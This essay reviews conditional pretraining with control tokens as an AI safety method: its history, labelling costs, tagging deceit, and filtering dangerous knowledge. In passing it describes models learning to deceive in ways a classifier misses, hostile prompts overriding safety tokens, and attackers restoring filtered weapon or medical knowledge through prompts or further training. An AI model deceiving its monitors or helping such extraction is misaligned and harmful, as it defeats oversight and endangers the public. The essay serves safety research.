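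*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) doesn't mention control tokens, and it places "the first part of dedicated safety training" in fine-tuning. The developers gave a model their written safety policy and had it reason about harmful and harmless requests. Another model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy, and the developers then trained Beam on the results without the policy in the prompt. They removed the policy so that Beam's behaviour would not depend on it, which is almost the reverse of conditional training, where a control token stays in the text to make the behaviour depend on it.

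That account is close to a statement that they did not use safety tokens in pretraining. It doesn't quite rule them out, since a developer might count labels on web text as data preparation rather than safety training. The report on Step 3.5 Flash provides similar evidence, because its list of metadata includes no grade for harm. A company's silence is much weaker evidence than either report, because companies often have commercial reasons not to describe their training data.

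Outsiders would find it hard to tell, by testing a finished assistant, whether it was pretrained with control tokens. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, models with very different pretraining behaved similarly after safety fine-tuning, and differences appeared only when the team trained them further. If a model is open, an unusual entry in its vocabulary might reveal a special token. Labels written as ordinary sentences, like Nvidia's, would add no such entry.

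## Why the method was slow to reach safety work in pretraining

In November 2023, Roger Dearnaley recommended Korbak and colleagues' experiment in a forum post, *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. P(DOOM) is his estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which the paper had lowered. He remarked in passing that conditional training was already five or six years old and that it was "a little sad" that nobody had shown its effectiveness sooner. He presumed that the classifiers had been the obstacle.

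He probably took the date from Korbak and colleagues. When they introduce the method, the earliest works they cite are the film-review generator of 2017 and the Facebook paper on summaries, which they date to 2018. The politeness token was older still. Dearnaley's remark also treats as one delay what were really several, of very different lengths:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness token, June 2016 | Tokens against toxic text, September 2020 | 4 years 3 months |
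| Tokens against toxic text, September 2020 | Comparison of methods in general pretraining, February 2023 | 2 years 5 months |
| Comparison of methods in general pretraining, February 2023 | Google's report on PaLM 2, May 2023 | 3 months |

The delay in the four years before 2020 is the easiest to explain. Early programs that used control tokens translated subtitles or wrote one-line film reviews, so they had little need for a token to prevent insults. That need arose with general models trained on web text, and CTRL, one such model, was only a year old when Gehman and colleagues tried their non-toxic token.

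Google's researchers had probably chosen control tokens before Korbak and colleagues published their work, because three months is too short to read about the method, label a corpus, and train and test a large model.

The period from 2020 to 2023 still needs explaining, as do the years after PaLM 2, when few other developers reported using the method. In 2020, toxicity tokens did no better in tests than training on clean text, which must have discouraged some people. Whatever the flaws in those tests, a reader in 2021 had little reason to try the tokens again on a much more expensive scale.

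### The cost of labelling

When Dearnaley blamed the classifiers, he could have meant that they cost too much to run or that they were not good enough. The cost is easy to estimate. A network with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to read one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N, because the software must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change the parameters. If a labeller with m parameters reads the corpus once, and the model trains on it once, labelling costs this fraction of the training:

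2m / 6N = m / 3N

The toxicity classifier in the 2023 experiment had 124 million parameters, the same number as the models. By this rule, labelling took a third as much computation as training. The classifier does not have to grow with the model, so using the same one for a model with 70 billion parameters would add 0.06% to the training computation.

The rule agrees well with the labelling compute that Castillo and colleagues report for Mancelle-3B. Their labeller, a version of Gemma 3, has about 4 billion parameters, so the rule gives a labelling compute of 44% of that used for training. They trained on the same text more than nine times but labelled it only once, which lowers the figure to about 5%. They estimate 5% to 10% with the repeated text, and around 50% if they had used fresh text throughout.

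Labelling a corpus can even take more compute than training on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and took their reference labels from a model with 9 billion. Running that model over the whole corpus would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute as training the largest model, which they call prohibitively expensive. They ran it only on a small sample, then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to predict its labels. By the same estimate, running the classifier over the whole corpus takes about 4% as much compute as training the largest model.

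Dearnaley suggests saving compute in a similar way, by using a small classifier to pick out suspicious text and a larger one to check it. If a 1-billion-parameter classifier processes all the training text for a 70-billion-parameter model and passes 5% of it to a labeller as large as that model, the two together use about 2% as much compute as the training. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can also reuse the labels for later models.

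Many developers already had toxicity labels, because filtering needs them too. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes using hand-written rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text before pretraining. A developer who has scored a document to decide whether to delete it could instead insert a token at almost no extra cost. The cost of labelling therefore does not explain why so few developers tried a toxicity token, though it may have discouraged them from using a large language model as the labeller.

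### What a labeller can recognise

Dearnaley proposed tags for much more than toxicity, including deceit, power-seeking, criminality, psychopathy, sexual content, emotions and fiction. The tags would mark the start and end of a passage, and the model would learn to write them. While the model generated text, the software would set the probability of any forbidden tag to zero. A customer-service program could block the tag for anger even if a program for writing novels allowed it.

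He argues that this is easier than catching deceit by a finished model, because the labeller only has to recognise lies by people who wrote before it existed and were not trying to fool it. Reinforcement learning against a classifier, by contrast, may teach a model to deceive in ways the classifier misses.

Deceit is still much harder to label than abuse. A labeller can recognise an insult from the words alone, but "The cheque is in the post" is a lie only if the writer knows it hasn't been sent. The labeller must also separate lying from writing about lies. One reader objected that a model barred from writing bad text could not warn anyone of danger. Dearnaley replied that the tag should go on the lie, not on an honest report of it.

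The labeller's misses matter most when a prompt makes deceit likely, which is also when blocking the tag is most needed. Suppose the labeller catches 80% of deceitful sentences and never tags an honest one. If one sentence in ten would otherwise be deceitful, blocking the tag leaves two deceitful sentences for every 90 honest ones, so deceit falls from 10% of the output to about 2%. If a hostile prompt raises the rate to nine in ten, blocking the tag leaves 18 deceitful sentences for every 10 honest ones, so 64% of the output is still deceitful.

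Rathi and Radford tested how bad labels affect filtering by flipping some of their labels at random. The first few errors weakened filtering the most, and then the effect levelled off. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing everything remotely suspicious, which somewhat weakened the model's other abilities but worked better in larger models. Korbak and colleagues had similarly reserved the good token for the safest sentences.

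Early toxicity classifiers often gave high scores to harmless comments that named a group, such as Muslims or gay people, because abusive comments name these groups so often. Detoxify, the classifier in the 2023 experiment, was trained on a dataset created to measure and reduce this bias. Conditional training keeps a wrongly marked sentence that a filter would delete, but it puts the bad token before it, so the mistake can still affect the model. A model that has seen a group's name mostly after the bad token will tend to avoid the subject when a user asks for good text.

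Dearnaley expected that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could label deceit fairly well. Another reader asked how anyone could have produced such labels before GPT-4 existed. The lack of a capable labeller probably explains why nobody had tried a deceit token. It doesn't explain the delay for toxicity, because the Nvidia team got good results in 2023 with Perspective API, which Gehman and colleagues had already used in 2020.

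### Requests in plain words

CTRL's users had to choose from a fixed list of codes. Eight months after CTRL, in May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could often do a task after reading a description or a few examples in the prompt. In 2022, the company presented InstructGPT, which it had fine-tuned on example answers and people's judgements to follow ordinary instructions. Users could now ask for a polite answer without anyone having to label a corpus first.

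Of the possible explanations, the focus on fine-tuning after pretraining best fits the gap between 2020 and 2023. In those years, Korbak and colleagues write, work on aligning models with human preferences "almost exclusively focused on making adjustments to pretrained LMs". A company that wants to sell an assistant needs instruction tuning anyway. *Gemma* reports that both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning improved the models in automatic tests and in people's ratings. Once a developer has set up this training, it can add examples of refusals and good manners to the same data.

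Dearnaley thinks instructions give weaker control, because anyone who writes part of the prompt can redirect the model. He expects a habit learned throughout pretraining to hold better, though he calls this an intuition. Mancelle's results under attack support him, but Mancelle keeps its labels in a separate channel. Hostile prompts overrode the ordinary tokens of 2020 much as they override instructions, so those tokens had no clear safety advantage to offset their inconvenience.

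The timing suggests that instruction tuning took away the demand for control tokens, but this evidence is circumstantial. It would be stronger if a developer had described weighing one method against the other. The two methods are compatible, so a developer could use both.

### Choosing the labels before the run

Castillo and colleagues call the need to choose labels in advance a major issue with conditional pretraining. They also estimate that developers leave alignment and control to roughly the last 1% of training tokens. Repeating that last stage costs far less than another pretraining run, though more than 1% as much, because reinforcement learning costs more per token. A company that changes its policy on medical advice would rather repeat that stage than wait for the next pretraining run.

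Beam's training shows how much freedom developers have when they make safety changes after pretraining. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, its developers trained a separate safety model from the same pretrained checkpoint, with its own examples and reinforcement learning. They then trained the final model to combine the behaviour of this safety "teacher" with that of another teacher trained for general ability. This lets a safety team revise its data without changing the pretraining corpus or delaying the other team.

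Dearnaley lists the slow pretraining cycle among the weaknesses of his proposal. He suggests that developers test new tags in fine-tuning, where mistakes are easier to fix, and add the successful ones to the next pretraining run. They have to pretrain again from time to time anyway to update the model's knowledge.

This advice assumes that how well a tag works in fine-tuning predicts how well it will work in pretraining. Sam and colleagues found that the effect of a warning tag depended on when they introduced it, so a developer might well discard a tag that failed in fine-tuning but would have worked in pretraining. Developers also faced the same problem of choosing in advance in 2016 as in 2023, so it can explain a lasting preference for post-training but not why interest grew when it did.

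### Small models and expensive experiments

By January 2026, Dearnaley had a different explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a survey of the field, he mostly blames the computing cost of pretraining experiments and the need for special skills that people can learn only by running them. His subject is broader than conditional training, since it includes adding new documents to the training data as well as labels. By his count, 26 months passed between the paper by Korbak and colleagues and the next academic paper directly on the subject, by Maini and colleagues. The third followed nine months later.

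Some earlier statements support this explanation. According to Dearnaley's survey, the 2021 paper *PALMS* proposed fine-tuning models on a small set of texts chosen for their values, but dismissed doing the same in pretraining as impractical. The survey also cites a 2025 paper which found that models tend to revert from their later training towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. That paper called early intervention "not particularly cost-effective and feasible", although its finding seems to favour it.

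The compute needed for pretraining was an obstacle. The rule for estimating training compute puts each of the main runs by Korbak and colleagues at about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each run by Maini and colleagues took about 2,500 times as many, and their models were still small by commercial standards.

The third paper in Dearnaley's count, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), needed even more compute. Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on Isambard-AI, an academic supercomputer. Kyle O'Brien, a member of the team, says their budget still limited them to simple models.

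Dearnaley summarises experiments that changed the documents in the corpus and did not use control tokens. According to this summary, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, while removing documents about badly behaved ones reduced it only to 31%. Adding documents only in mid-training, a stage near the end of pretraining, gave about half of the benefit with a tenth of the added text. If control tokens worked the same way, developers could choose their labels late and test them with little compute. Korbak and colleagues found some benefit from tokens in the last tenth of training, but the models in that experiment were tiny.

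Such experiments are becoming easier to afford. Rathi and Radford, for example, trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on eight processors. This fits the timing of the papers, with a long pause after 2023 and several studies from 2025 onwards.

Expense better explains the delay at universities than at large companies, which could have paid for a proper test. Companies hesitated for a different reason, because a mistake in pretraining can spoil an entire run and before 2023 nobody had published a comparison for general text on a sizeable model. The Nvidia study then showed benefits at 8.3 billion parameters, and Google used the method in PaLM 2. After that, the small size of the models in the other studies was no longer a very good reason not to try the method.

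### Filtering dangerous knowledge

Training on text marked as bad may help a model to recognise insults, but if that text includes instructions for making a weapon, the model learns those too. An attacker may then extract them with a clever prompt, the token for bad text, or further training. Dearnaley concedes that it would be unwise to publish the parameters of a model with a working tag for criminality.

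Rathi and Radford tested filtering as a way to keep knowledge out. Their models were too small to show any real ability with weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving related subjects such as biology. They filtered in three ways:

- Document filtering deletes every document that a classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking leaves the medical words in place but does not train the model to predict them.
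- Token removal also replaces these words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

They measured the damage by estimating how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with token removal, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing they had used. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. With any of the three methods, the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on two medical examinations. Filtering single words slightly lowered its scores in biology but not in other subjects.

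Knowledge removed in this way is also hard to put back. Rathi and Radford compared token removal with a leading method for making a finished model forget. After token removal, an attacker needed 13 times as much training text to restore the medical knowledge. They also cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and others, in which a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters resisted such training ten times better than models with the best safeguards added afterwards. But filtering did not protect that model against an attacker who put the missing facts in the prompt.

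Token removal left the models without medical knowledge, yet after training to refuse medical questions, they did so about twice as often as an ordinary model and refused hardly any other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxicity is different because insults consist mostly of ordinary words that also appear elsewhere in the training data. That may be why filtering worked well for medical knowledge, while Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made a model slightly less safe.

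Filtering is therefore better for dangerous subjects, and labelling may be better for offensive ways of writing. This division is imperfect because much dangerous knowledge also has peaceful uses. Rathi and Radford think developers could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing knowledge later with a reasonable amount of further training.

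These studies appeared too late to explain what developers did before 2023, but they help explain why the method has stayed uncommon since, as concern has shifted from rude chatbots to biological weapons. Developers may also filter partly out of habit. Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and personal information, though tokens could mark both, and they plan further filters for individual harms.

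### Separate groups of researchers

Perhaps the people who worried about safety did not know about a technique from machine translation. There are some signs of this. The Nvidia team seems to have overlooked the dialogue experiments of Xu and colleagues, and in 2026 Dearnaley still believed that Korbak and colleagues were the first to modify a whole pretraining corpus for alignment. He is wrong if a token meant to prevent offensive replies counts as alignment rather than only as safety, a distinction he draws himself.

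Alignment researchers also did not always know of each other's work. One reader of Dearnaley's 2023 post said that the paper by Korbak and colleagues was less well known than it should be. For his survey, Dearnaley asked Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had written an influential post on the subject, whether he had read the earlier posts. Turner could not remember. Dearnaley concludes that he, Turner and a third writer, Beren Millidge, may each have come to the idea separately.

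O'Brien describes a similar gap in more recent work. He believes that he and his colleagues were among the first in the safety community to learn about mid-training, through studying a report on an open model. He also finds that when safety researchers train a finished model further, they often do not mix in some of its earlier training data, a step well known to people who work on capabilities. The model then forgets things or becomes incoherent. He sympathises, since even the safety literature is hard to keep up with. His remarks concern other techniques and a later period, so it is a guess that control tokens suffered from the same problem.

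Ignorance of the method may have delayed its use before 2023, but it cannot be the main reason why large developers reported so little about it afterwards. In their 2023 paper, Korbak and colleagues connected their method to controlled text generation, the toxicity experiments of 2020 and the Decision Transformer, so at least one group of alignment researchers knew all three lines of work. Two of them, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, were also affiliated with Anthropic, which means that at least one large developer had people who knew the method well.

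### Use without a description

Google seems to have kept using the method. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's report on a later family of models, mentions "data filtering and conditional pre-training" among its safety measures. The list meant to explain these measures covers filtering, a test of how easily the model can be steered towards different viewpoints, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not conditional pretraining.

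The phrase most likely means control tokens of the kind Google had used in PaLM 2. But readers cannot learn from it which properties the labels described, how much of the text had them, or whether they made the finished models any safer. Someone searching the literature for experiments on conditional pretraining would easily miss the phrase.

If a company can use the method in its main product and mention it in only two words, others may have used it without mentioning it at all. Published descriptions of training data are usually too general to show whether they did. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for instance, states that the company collects data by crawling the public web and by licensing it, but this doesn't show whether labels were added later. Adoption since 2023 may therefore have been faster than publications suggest.

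This suspicion has limits. Beam's developers summarize their safety work as filtering and post-training, which strengthens the impression that they did not use control tokens. Google's own *Gemma* likewise describes filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Google may have left the tokens out of Gemma because anyone can download the model and could have used a bad token, or it may have used them and not mentioned it.

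Other companies have become interested in safety during pretraining, though not necessarily in control tokens. Dearnaley's survey quotes an OpenAI job advertisement for a team on pretraining safety. The team's aims include safer starting points for later training and designs that give developers more control over what a model can do.
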